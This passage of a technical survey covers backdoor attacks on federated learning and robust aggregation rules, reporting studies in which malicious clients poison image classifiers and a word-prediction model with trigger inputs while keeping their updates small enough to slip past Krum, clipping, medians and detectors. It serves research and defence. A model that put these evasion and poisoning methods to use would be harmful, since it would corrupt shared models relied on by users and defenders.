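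The tests on handwritten digits used ten clients, each with images of only three digits. The one malicious client enlarged its updates and took part in every round. Before the repair, nearly every attack succeeded.

Pruning alone was unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested it on 18 backdoors, each of which made the model read one digit as another. It brought the success rate below 10% for only five of them when it used rankings and seven when it used votes. It removed a backdoor that turned 9s into 1s, but had no effect on one that turned 9s into 5s. The second backdoor probably shared neurons with the main task, so the server could not prune those neurons without losing accuracy.

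Setting extreme parameters to zero also failed on its own, except in a very small network. In a larger network, the backdoor can spread over many spare neurons without needing extreme values in any of them. The two methods together did much better, as the table shows. All figures are averages in per cent, and those for Fashion-MNIST cover nine backdoors.

| Dataset and repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
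|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, without further training | 98.3 | 94.4 | 99.7 | 8.4 |
| Digits, with further training | 98.3 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, without further training | 88.1 | 82.5 | 99.7 | 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with further training | 88.1 | 86.4 | 99.7 | 6.4 |

Further training recovered much of the lost accuracy, but on Fashion-MNIST it also let part of the backdoor return, because the malicious client takes part in this training too. The repair was also less effective in some cases than on average. For example, one backdoor on digits still worked 26% of the time after the full repair.

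Repair excludes no client, so it produces no false positives in the usual sense. The server also doesn't need to see individual updates during training, and can combine repair with any aggregation rule. But the server cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, so it has to use ordinary accuracy alone to decide when to stop pruning.

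## Does an accurate average keep a backdoor out?

The guarantees for robust rules limit how far corrupt clients can move the shared model from the best possible one. Yin and colleagues define the best model as the one with the lowest *population loss*, the average loss over all inputs the data source could produce. Each input is weighted by how often it occurs, so rare inputs get very little weight.

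A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains it, a model that gets all of these wrong loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time varies by about 0.3 points by chance, which is 300 times as much. The test set would probably not contain any trigger inputs.

A tight enough guarantee would still exclude the backdoor, because the attack must fail if every backdoored model lies farther from the best model than the guarantee allows. The Reddit experiments give an idea of how tight it would have to be. The backdoored models for the pasta sentence were between 0.33 and 1.12 away from the shared model, which had 10 million parameters. In a model of that size, shifting every parameter by only 0.0001 produces a distance of 0.32.

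The guarantee for bowl-shaped losses also depends on how strongly training pulls each parameter back to its best value. In an earlier example, each step removed 10% of the distance to that value and the aggregation rule added an error of 0.001, so the distance settled at 0.01. For a parameter that matters only for one input in 100,000, the pull could be 100,000 times weaker, and the same error would make the distance settle at 1,000. But the error may be far smaller than 0.001, because few honest clients change such a parameter at all.

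### Parameters that honest clients leave alone

Suppose nine honest clients send 0 for some parameter and the attacker sends 30. The plain average is 3, but the median and the 10% trimmed mean are both 0. If the server uses the median, the attacker cannot change this parameter as long as more than half of the clients in the round send 0.

In the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the parameters were *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If only five of the 100 clients in a round have typed "Astoria", the other 95 send an update of 0 for its embedding, so the median is 0 whatever the five send.

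A rare trigger word helps the attacker under plain averaging because honest clients seldom overwrite its embedding. Using the median instead blocks the attacker because the word is rare, but for the same reason it also stops the model from learning the word from the honest clients who do type it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the median protects against model replacement. But the remaining 6% of the parameters, about 600,000, help process every sentence, so honest clients change them in every round, and their updates differ.

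### Small pushes inside the honest spread

In the running example, the tenth client can set the median anywhere from 0.005 to 0.01. Since the server moves the parameter by a tenth of the median, the client's choice makes a difference of at most 0.0005 per round. If the client takes part in 600 rounds and nothing pulls the parameter back, the difference can add up to 0.3, which is the distance the attacker needs.

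The median therefore slows the attack from one round to hundreds but does not prevent it, and the attacker can send an ordinary number in each round.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle. Colluding corrupt clients use their own data to estimate how much each parameter varies among honest clients. They then train a backdoored model whose parameters all stay within that variation, and every corrupt client sends that same model. If the data is i.i.d., they don't need to see any honest client's data, because their own is a representative sample.

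The experiments used 51 clients, 12 of them corrupt. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, and the corrupt clients tried to make the model assign every image with the square to one particular class. The table gives the results in per cent. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then takes their trimmed mean.

| Rule | Attack success: digits | Attack success: CIFAR-10 | Accuracy: digits | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 |
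|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | none | none | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| Plain average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

The plain average did much better than the robust rules. Under plain averaging, the 12 corrupt clients have 24% of the weight. The trimmed mean variant in this test keeps the 27 values closest to the median. The corrupt clients' 12 identical values are near the middle, so they will usually be kept and have 44% of the weight (12/27). If Krum picks the malicious model, the corrupt clients have all the weight.

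Plain averaging is still not a defence. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes in another test on digits, the backdoor worked on every trigger image under plain averaging too. A single client can also defeat plain averaging by scaling up its update.

The CIFAR-10 results need some caution because the network was weak, reaching only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Honest clients' updates differ more when the model has not learned the task well, so attackers can alter theirs further without standing out. Baruch and colleagues also do not report the robust rules' accuracy without an attack, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the rules themselves.

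The results are consistent with the theorems. The clients held i.i.d. data, as the theorems require, but the theorems allow an error that grows with the share of clients that are corrupt, and that error was large enough to include a backdoor.

### Why Krum is especially weak

Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so if it picks an attacker's update, the attacker replaces the model without having to scale the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this in a round with 1,000 clients. The honest updates were widely scattered, and the attacker submitted models close to the current shared model. Even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients, Krum was very likely to pick one of the attacker's models.

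The geometry of high-dimensional space explains why. Suppose again that the model has 10,000 parameters and that honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. The squared distance from the centre to an honest update is about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Two honest updates deviate from the centre independently, so the squared distance between them is about 200.

Krum selects the update with the smallest squared distances to its neighbours. An update at the centre has a squared distance of about 100 to each honest update, half the squared distance between two honest updates. If the attacker's backdoor requires a model at distance 5 from the centre, the squared distance rises to about 125, and Krum still selects the attacker's update. Adding honest clients doesn't change this, because none of them is likely to be near the centre.

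With a single parameter, some honest client is usually close to the middle, which is why Krum looked harmless in the running example.

*Multi-Krum* averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of returning one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it similarly vulnerable, although the attacker has to enlarge its update again so that averaging doesn't cancel its effect.

### Rare inputs as triggers

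An attacker who changes the model slowly succeeds only if honest clients' training doesn't undo the changes. Wang and colleagues therefore chose triggers they call *edge-case* inputs. These are natural inputs that a normal model would classify correctly, but they occur so rarely that honest clients probably have no examples of them.

For CIFAR-10, "Attack of the Tails" used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset lacks, labelled "truck". For digits, it used 7s that priests had written in Swedish church records, labelled "1". A third backdoor was meant to make the model classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

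In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server picked ten of 200 clients per round. When Wang and colleagues compared defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round, so only 1% of updates were malicious, compared with 24% in the experiments by Baruch and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One only changes its training data and otherwise follows the prescribed procedure. The other also controls the training and keeps its model within a set distance of the shared model throughout.

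When Wang and colleagues tuned that distance carefully, the attacker that controlled its own training got past every defence they compared: clipping, weak differential privacy, Krum, Multi-Krum and a version of the geometric median. On digits, the clipping limit was 2, tighter than the limit of 3 that had stopped the attack in Sun and colleagues' test.

Attacks that changed only the training data were less reliable. They tend to produce large updates, which both Krum and Multi-Krum rejected on CIFAR-10. Clipping and the geometric median did not keep the backdoor out, probably because each malicious update could still add a small part of it. On tweets, Krum stopped this attack but Multi-Krum did not. Krum is a fairly good defence against an attacker that only changes its data, but a poor one against an attacker that stays close to the shared model.

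Wang and colleagues also gave honest clients some of the rare examples, correctly labelled. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients received more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they had half of them. This supports the explanation that edge-case backdoors succeed because only the attacker trains on those inputs.

Wang and colleagues also found it easier to insert the backdoor into wider networks. Smaller networks resisted it better but were less accurate on ordinary inputs. This is consistent with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' view that spare capacity makes backdoors possible.

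An edge-case backdoor affects few people, which limits the damage. But Wang and colleagues argue that those people may all belong to one small group, such as people with unusual handwriting or people who wear a particular traditional dress. Such a failure would barely change the average accuracy across all users.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are unavoidable in principle. Their main theorem starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker can get the same wrong answer from the original input by changing the parameters of one layer, so that the layer produces the values it would have produced for the altered input.

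The theorem limits how large this change to the parameters has to be:

size of the change ≤ ε × √(number of trigger examples)/ρ

Here ε is the size of the input alteration that fools the normal model, and ρ measures how easily the layer separates the examples. If ε is 0.1, ρ is 2 and there are 100 trigger examples, a change of size 0.5 is enough. A model that is easy to fool with altered inputs therefore has a backdoored version close by.

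The theorem applies only if the layer can treat all the examples, ordinary ones and triggers, as independent of one another, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images plus the triggers, the layer would need more than 50,000 neurons. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists. Whether an attacker can move the shared model to it depends on the aggregation rule and the honest clients.

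Wang and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to check whether a finished model gives the right answer on every possible input, which means that no known method can do so quickly in all cases. But the proof relies on specially constructed networks, and a defender may be content to detect most backdoors in the networks used in practice.

According to the last result, a backdoor can occupy such a tiny region of the possible inputs that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly miss it. For example, if each of 784 pixels has a random brightness between 0 and 1, the chance that the average brightness exceeds 0.75 is less than one in 10^42. (The paper's proof sketch puts the cut-off at 0.5, which half of all such images exceed, but this is probably a slip, since a higher cut-off works.) However, real photographs don't resemble random pixels, and some detectors do find real triggers,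 such as ARGUS, which reconstructs small patches quite reliably.

These results make a universal detector very unlikely. They are much less informative about how well a given rule will work against a given attacker, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Natural-looking triggers in 2026

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tested robust aggregation rules and detectors against triggers that could pass for part of the scene. In one task, they used an image-editing model to put sunglasses on people in photographs, which was meant to make the classifier label these people's hair as black. In another, a small blue cap above a stop sign was meant to make the classifier report a different sign.

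Herath and colleagues compared two attacks with the same triggers, using eight clients with heterogeneous data. Two of the clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. In the basic attack, the malicious clients trained on a mixture of clean and trigger images and did not scale their updates. The other attack, SABLE, also trains the network to represent an image with the trigger very differently from the same image without it, and to keep its parameters close to those of the shared model.

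The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for the basic attack and then for SABLE. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are standard image networks, and FilterFL is a backdoor detector from 2025.

| Defence | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.2 / 81.3 | 91.6 / 91.7 | 96.6 / 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 / 86.5 | 84.7 / 83.6 | 97.8 / 99.4 |
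| Multi-Krum | 52.1 / 84.5 | 79.1 / 94.5 | 63.4 / 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 / 59.8 | 70.3 / 80.2 | 98.8 / 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 / 87.8 | 57.6 / 78.1 | 89.8 / 90.0 |

The trimmed mean made little difference to either attack. Multi-Krum considerably weakened the basic attack but not SABLE. This is to be expected, because Multi-Krum judges updates by distance and SABLE keeps that distance small. Under Multi-Krum, SABLE also lowered accuracy somewhat. On faces with ResNet-18, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained.

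FLAME did far worse here than in the tests by Abacha and colleagues, where it brought average attack success rates below 2%. The networks, triggers and share of malicious clients all differed, so it is hard to say which mattered most. A low attack success rate in one set of tests is weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

The study gives no success rate for a model trained without malicious clients. Such a model would also get some hair colours wrong, so part of the attack's success on faces may be ordinary error, though such error is unlikely to explain rates near 100% on traffic signs. Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial patches underestimate the threat, but they did not test patches in the same set-up, so the comparison is indirect.

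The tests of SABLE also left out the median. SABLE steers the backdoor away from the parameters that matter most for clean images. If honest clients rarely change the remaining parameters, the median might block part of the attack.

A quarter of the clients were malicious, which is a large share. In a further test with ten clients, Herath and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 40%. At the low end, the trimmed mean resisted SABLE better than plain averaging did, but at 40% the attack always succeeded under all three aggregation rules they tried.

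Overall, the evidence is against relying on an accurate average to keep backdoors out. In experiments by Baruch and colleagues and by Herath and colleagues, and in the *BackFed* benchmark, robust rules let backdoors through when the attacker controlled between 10% and 25% of the clients and sent updates of ordinary size. The evidence for attackers with about 1% of the updates is thinner and comes mainly from the edge-case experiments, in which the attacker chose inputs that no honest client had.

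### Momentum as a reply

Small pushes work because they are hard to distinguish from honest variation in any one round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this weakness affects every rule that handles each round separately, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

Such a rule treats the updates in a round as an unlabelled heap, so corrupt clients can again create two situations that the server cannot tell apart. The server receives the same ambiguous mixture in the next round, so longer training doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For bowl-shaped losses, the final loss can stay above the minimum by an amount of order

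α × σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ is the curvature of the loss. The excess is therefore larger when honest clients vary more or when the bowl is flatter.

The remedy is for the server to use information from past gradients. With *client momentum*, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. This average partly cancels random noise but keeps any push that is always in the same direction.

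Suppose each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the latest gradient, and the noise is independent from round to round. The standard deviation of the honest values then falls to about 23% of what it was, for example from 0.1 to 0.023. A corrupt client that always pushes by 0.02 is now almost one standard deviation from the centre, up from a fifth. If the average keeps 99% of its old value, the honest standard deviation falls to 0.007, and the same push is nearly three standard deviations from the centre.

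Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with momentum converges when the server uses a suitable robust aggregation rule. The attacker can still shift the aggregate, but only within a much narrower range, so a slow attack takes longer, or fails if honest data counteracts it even weakly.

Their proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Momentum reduces noise that changes from round to round, such as variation in which examples a client uses, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between clients. If one person photographs mostly ships and another mostly frogs, their running averages still differ after a thousand rounds, and an attacker can hide within that difference.

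The method also needs clients that return often. Clients do so in a hospital network where everyone takes part in every round, but in the Reddit task they return so rarely that their previous gradients were computed on a model that has long since changed. The set of corrupt clients must stay the same too. If different clients can be corrupt in each round, no method can avoid the excess loss, because a client's past behaviour is then no evidence of whether it is honest now.

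Karimireddy and colleagues do not present momentum as a defence against backdoors, which they call "orthogonal" to the attacks they study and leave as an open problem. Their guarantee concerns the average loss, which a rare trigger barely changes.

### Guarantees about predictions

A *certificate* is a different kind of guarantee. It guarantees that the model's answer on a single input would have been the same without the corrupt clients, as long as there are no more than a certain number of them. Because it applies to each input separately, it holds for rare inputs as well as common ones.

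Voting is one way to obtain a certificate. The server divides the clients into fixed groups, trains a separate model with each group and lets the models vote on every input. A corrupt client can influence only its own group's model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes.

Suppose that 1,000 clients form 50 groups, and each group trains its own model. For some photograph, 35 models vote "airplane" and ten vote "truck", a lead of 25. Twelve corrupt clients can reduce that lead to one but no further, so the answer stays "airplane" whichever 12 clients are corrupt, whatever they send and however long they have been attacking.

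The server can calculate this number from the votes alone, without knowing the trigger or assuming that the data are i.i.d. The certificate also holds if an attacker has already corrupted some of the models, because changing 12 votes back would not change the winner.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only 20 clients instead of 1,000. By the earlier formula, 1/√(nK), the sampling error of a single model is about seven times (√50) that of a model trained on all 1,000. Voting recovers some of this loss, but it cannot help if every group has too little data to learn the task.

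The certificate's limit is also a number of corrupt clients rather than a share of them. With 50 groups, no answer can be safe against more than 24 corrupt clients. In a system with a million phones, protecting against 1% of them takes more than 20,000 groups, each with fewer than 50 phones. Voting is therefore more practical when there are a moderate number of clients, each with a lot of data.

Random noise can also provide a certificate. With client-level differential privacy at ε = 1, one client can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 2.7. Suppose a photograph would be classified as "airplane" in 90% of random training runs and "truck" in 5%. One client can lower the probability of "airplane" to no less than 33% and raise that of "truck" to no more than 14%, so "airplane" remains the most likely answer. With two clients, the limits are 12% and 37%, so "airplane"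 is no longer guaranteed to be the most likely answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples. Their argument concerns whether small changes to the parameters could create a backdoor. A voting certificate avoids this difficulty by limiting how many models an attacker can influence. It guarantees that the corrupt clients did not decide the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

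Edge-case inputs are difficult for certificates too. If hardly any honest client has a Southwest plane in its training data, the honest models may classify it differently. With 20 votes for "airplane" and 16 for "truck", the answer is safe against one corrupt client but not against two.

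## What happens to honest clients with unusual data?

Suppose ten clients take part in a round. Seven of them write the standard form of a language and three write a minority dialect. For one parameter, the seven send an update of 0, because the shared model already suits them, and the three send 1. The mean of the ten updates is 0.3, but the median is 0. Krum also returns 0, and so does a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end. The model then doesn't change, and the same thing happens in the next round, so it never learns the dialect.

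If the three clients were attackers, the server would receive the same ten numbers, but the right answer would be 0, because the goal is to average only the honest updates. Any rule gives the same result in both cases, while the right answers are 0 and 0.3, so every rule is off by at least 0.15 in one of them.

Three of the seven clients that send 0 may instead be attackers copying the majority to suppress the dialect. The honest clients are then four that send 0 and three that send 1, and their average is 3/7, or about 0.43. A server that must allow for three attackers can't exclude this possibility, so every aggregation rule is off by at least 0.21 in some case.

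*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to prove a general limit on rules whose error is at most ρ times the largest distance between an honest update and the honest average. If four clients send 0 and three attackers send 1, the honest clients agree completely and that distance is 0, so the rule must return exactly 0. If all seven clients are honest, the rule still returns 0, but the honest average is 3/7. The error is then 0.43 and the largest distance is 0.57, so ρ must be at least 0.75. For a corrupt fraction α, ρ must be at least the smaller of α/(1 − 2α) and 1. No such rule exists once half of the clients are corrupt.

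The proof for i.i.d. data also used two situations that the server can't tell apart. But in that proof the honest clients differed only by chance, so the unavoidable error shrank as each client collected more data. More data wouldn't help here, because the dialect speakers would still send 1 even if each of them typed a hundred times as much.

### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with median aggregation and no attacker. It predicted 16.2% of next words correctly, about a sixth fewer than the 19.3% with plain averaging. They explain that federated averaging is designed to let a client with unusual data move the shared model, whereas the median limits updates that go against the majority. Part of the loss probably comes from rare words, which the median keeps the model from learning.

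In the *BackFed* test on handwritten characters, the median lowered accuracy even more, by about 21 points without an attacker. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show which clients' accuracy fell.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) divided MNIST digits among 20 honest clients so that the clients' data differed, and made each digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. When they divided the data at random instead, all four methods reached between 97.7% and 98.8%.

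According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits, so they failed almost completely on the rest despite an overall accuracy of 80%. The test data must have been unbalanced too, because a model that has learned only three of the ten digits can't get more than 30% right on a balanced test. A client with only rare digits would have received a useless model, even though there was no attack.

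The robust rules are designed to find a typical update, but with such data there isn't one. If six clients send −1 and five send 1, the average is −0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, ignoring nearly half of the clients.

*Centred clipping* lost no accuracy in this test, scoring 98.8%. The server starts with a guess at the average, limits how far each update can differ from it, and then averages the results. In the dialect example, with a guess of 0 and a limit of 0.5, the three dialect speakers' updates count as 0.5 each and the result is 0.15. With a limit of 1 or more, the result is the full average of 0.3.

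Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use. The right clipping limit depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server doesn't know, but one simple setting worked in all their experiments. Like ordinary clipping, centred clipping leaves small malicious updates unchanged, so its good accuracy is not evidence that it blocks backdoors.

### How disagreement limits every rule

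To state the limit for real models, one needs a measure of how much honest clients disagree. Let gᵢ be the gradient on all the data of honest client i, and let g be the average of these gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that, for every possible model,

average over honest clients of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ ζ²

where ‖gᵢ − g‖ is the distance between the two gradients. If all ten clients in the dialect example are honest, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. With i.i.d. data and plenty of it, ζ would be close to 0.

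Their lower bound applies to every training method that has to cope with a corrupt fraction α. For any such method, there are honest clients with disagreement of at most ζ² for which the final model satisfies

loss − lowest possible loss ≥ c × αζ²/μ

‖g‖² ≥ c × αζ²

The loss here is the average over honest clients, μ is the smallest curvature of this bowl-shaped loss, and c is a constant independent of the other quantities. The value of g is 0 at the best model, so the second line means that training stops short of that model. Neither line contains the number of rounds or the amount of data.

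An example with a small group of very unusual clients shows where αζ² comes from. Suppose a tenth of the clients send the value a and the rest send 0. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.1a and the disagreement is 0.09a². If the disagreement can be at most ζ² = 1, a can be as large as 3.33, which makes the average 0.33. If the tenth are attackers, the right answer is 0. Every rule receives the same values in both cases, so it must be off by at least 0.17 in one of them. Its squared error in that case is at least 0.028, about a quarter of αζ².

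The bound concerns the worst case. No rule can guarantee a smaller error for every group of clients with this much disagreement, but the error for a particular group may be smaller.

### The corrupt fraction at which every method fails

A fixed limit ζ² is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from least-squares regression, which fits a line to data. Two clients hold one data point each, and the model has a single parameter θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. Their average is θ/2, so the squared distance of each from it is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does.

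They therefore allow the disagreement to grow with the average gradient:

average over honest clients of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ ζ² + B²‖g‖²

(Their paper uses G for ζ.) Now ζ² bounds the disagreement that remains at the best model, where g is 0, and B measures how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. In the regression example, ζ = 0 and B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee a limited error only if

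α < 1/(2 + B²)

This threshold is called the *breakdown point*. It is one half if B is 0, as in the older theory, but a third if B² = 1 and a quarter if B² = 2. Below the threshold, the guaranteed error in the loss can't be smaller than

(1/(8μ)) × α/(1 − (2 + B²)α) × ζ²

The table gives this bound for μ = 1 and ζ² = 1.

| Corrupt fraction α | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
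| 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 0.24 | 0.058 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | no limit |

B has little effect on the bound when few clients are corrupt, but a large effect near the breakdown point. For example, when B² = 2, raising the share of corrupt clients from 20% to 24% makes the bound six times as large.

An honest majority doesn't guarantee a good model, because some honest clients may have no data relevant to a parameter. Suppose four of ten clients are honest and always have a gradient of 0 for that parameter. Three others pull it towards 0 and the last three pull it towards 1,000, and one of these two groups is corrupt. The best value for the honest clients is either 0 or 1,000, but the four neutral clients' gradients give no information about which. The possible error can be made arbitrarily large by replacing 1,000 with a larger number.

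The formula gives the same threshold for this case. Whichever group is corrupt, three honest clients have some gradient g₁ and four have 0. Their average is 3g₁/7, and the average squared distance from it is 12g₁²/49, which is 4/3 times the square of the average, so B² = 4/3. The breakdown point is therefore 1/(2 + 4/3) = 0.3, which equals the share of corrupt clients. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses the same three groups, with losses that are almost flat for the neutral clients.

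They also tested a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images from a single class, and one to nine corrupt clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum all failed to converge when more than a quarter of the clients were corrupt, even with the neighbour averaging described below. This is consistent with a breakdown point well below one half, but it doesn't prove that the breakdown point was a quarter, because another rule might have converged with more corrupt clients.

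An operator can't easily work out B. For convex losses, the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ measures the least curvature of the average loss. If L is ten times μ, then B² = 19, and a guarantee based on this value holds only if at most 1 client in 21 is corrupt. The true threshold may be higher, since the formula can overstate B.

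Karimireddy and colleagues point out a way around the lower bound. If ζ = 0, every honest client's gradient is 0 at the best model, so a single model suits all of them. Their updates then become more alike as training goes on, and an attacker's update stands out. They prove that training can reach the best model despite corrupt clients, as long as B² is below 1/(60cα), where c is now a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 10% corrupt clients, the proof requires B² to be below about 0.17.

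Very large networks come closest to this condition because they can fit almost all of their training data. A large language model could recognise the dialect from the preceding words and predict well for both groups. But different people can continue the same sentence differently, so some disagreement will probably remain. The spare capacity that helps a model fit both groups also leaves room for a backdoor that hardly affects ordinary accuracy, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out.

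### Averaging in random groups

One remedy is to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, called *bucketing*, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages.

Suppose the server sorts the ten clients in the dialect example into five random pairs and takes the median of the pair averages. With probability 2/3, the three dialect speakers end up in different pairs. The pair averages are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a median of 0.5. Otherwise two of them share a pair, and the median is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, close to the true average of 0.3. The model now learns the dialect, although the result of each round is off by 0.2 or 0.3.

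Grouping also helps attackers. If the three clients are corrupt and send 30 instead of 1, the median of the pair averages is 15 in two rounds out of three, whereas the median of the single updates is still 0. Averaging updates in groups of s divides the typical squared distance between honest updates by s, but it can also multiply the share of corrupt values by s. With pairs, the median is safe only if fewer than a quarter of the clients are corrupt.

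The table gives the accuracy in per cent for groups of two. The two left columns come from the test with rare digits and no attacker. The right columns come from a test with equally common digits, in which five of 25 clients were corrupt and all copied the same honest client. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a *mimic* attack. No filter can single out the copies as abnormal, because an honest client sent the same update.

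| Rule | No attack | No attack, grouped | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Without an attack, grouping recovered most of the accuracy that the median and the geometric median had lost, and about a third of what Krum had lost. Under the mimic attack, it raised the accuracy of these rules by 12 to 16 points. No robust rule beat the plain average by more than 0.03 points in either test, but neither test included an attacker who sends extreme values, the case in which plain averaging fails.

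These experiments measure only accuracy on ordinary inputs, not resistance to backdoors. Grouping gives more influence to all updates that differ from the majority, and these may include backdoored ones.

### Averaging with nearest neighbours

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object in *Fixing by Mixing* that an unlucky random grouping helps the attacker. Their alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, is deterministic. The server chooses f, the number of corrupt clients it wants to tolerate. It then replaces each update with the average of the K − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and applies a robust rule to the results.

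An aggregation rule can be rated by a coefficient κ, where the rule's squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. If a fraction α of clients is corrupt, no rule can have a κ below α/(1 − 2α), which is 0.125 for α = 0.1. The trimmed mean has a κ of the same order as this minimum. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, κ stays around 1 or higher however few clients are corrupt, which is consistent with the accuracy they lose when there is no attack. In the example with six clients at −1 and five at 1, the median's squared error is 0.83 times the average squared distance, although all 11 clients are honest.

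Mixing reduces κ to at most

8α/(1 − α) × (κ + 1)

For a rule with κ = 1, this gives 0.16 when 1% of the clients are corrupt. When 10% are corrupt, it gives 1.78, which is no improvement on 1, so the case for mixing at that share depends on experiments.

*Fixing by Mixing* reports accuracy under five attacks on MNIST, with very uneven data, 17 clients and four attackers. The attacks include the small pushes of Baruch and colleagues and the mimic attack. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that damaged it most. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without any corrupt clients.

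| Rule | Alone | With random groups | With nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing improved the worst result of every rule by at least 17 points. Random grouping made the geometric median worse, probably because four attackers among 17 clients can spoil four of nine pairs, which is nearly half. The median and the trimmed mean gave the same result with groups because dropping four of nine values at each end leaves only the median.

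The figures are each model's highest accuracy at any point in training, so the final model may do worse. Even the best worst-case result is 19 points below the result of training without attackers. The tests always included attackers, so they don't show how mixing affects accuracy when there are none.

Whether mixing helps the dialect speakers depends on f. With f = 1, the server averages each update with its eight nearest neighbours. The seven clients that sent 0 then count as 0.22 and the three dialect speakers as 0.33, so the median is 0.22. With f = 2, the median is 0.125. With f = 3, each of the seven zeros is averaged only with the other six, and the median is 0 again. Even with mixing, a server that prepares for three attackers can still ignore three honest clients, as expected from the argument at the start of this section.

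### When the plain average does better

Robust rules are designed for attackers who can send anything. Peng and colleagues study a weaker attacker who changes the labels of some training examples but otherwise follows the training procedure. They have in mind email users who mark spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter.

An attacker that can only corrupt labels can't choose its update freely. Let A be the greatest distance from a corrupt client's gradient to the honest average, and ξ the greatest distance from an honest client's gradient to that average. If honest clients differ a lot, A is hardly larger than ξ, and a rule that discards extreme updates mostly discards honest ones.

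Suppose six honest clients send 0, three honest clients send 1 and an attacker sends −1. The honest average is 0.33. The plain mean of all ten updates is 0.2, while the median is 0. The mean is closer to the honest average even though it includes the attacker's update. The median would be closer only if the attacker sent a number below −3 or above 3.67, well outside the honest range.

Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the true gradient once training has run long enough, and prove that the plain mean's error is of order α²A². No practical method can guarantee an error below the order of α² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The mean is therefore as good as any rule when A is at most about as large as ξ. They show that this condition holds for a simple classifier if each honest client has examples of only one class and no two share a class.

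The table compares the bounds under this condition, in units of ξ² and without constants. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average.

| Rule | Bound | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | α² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
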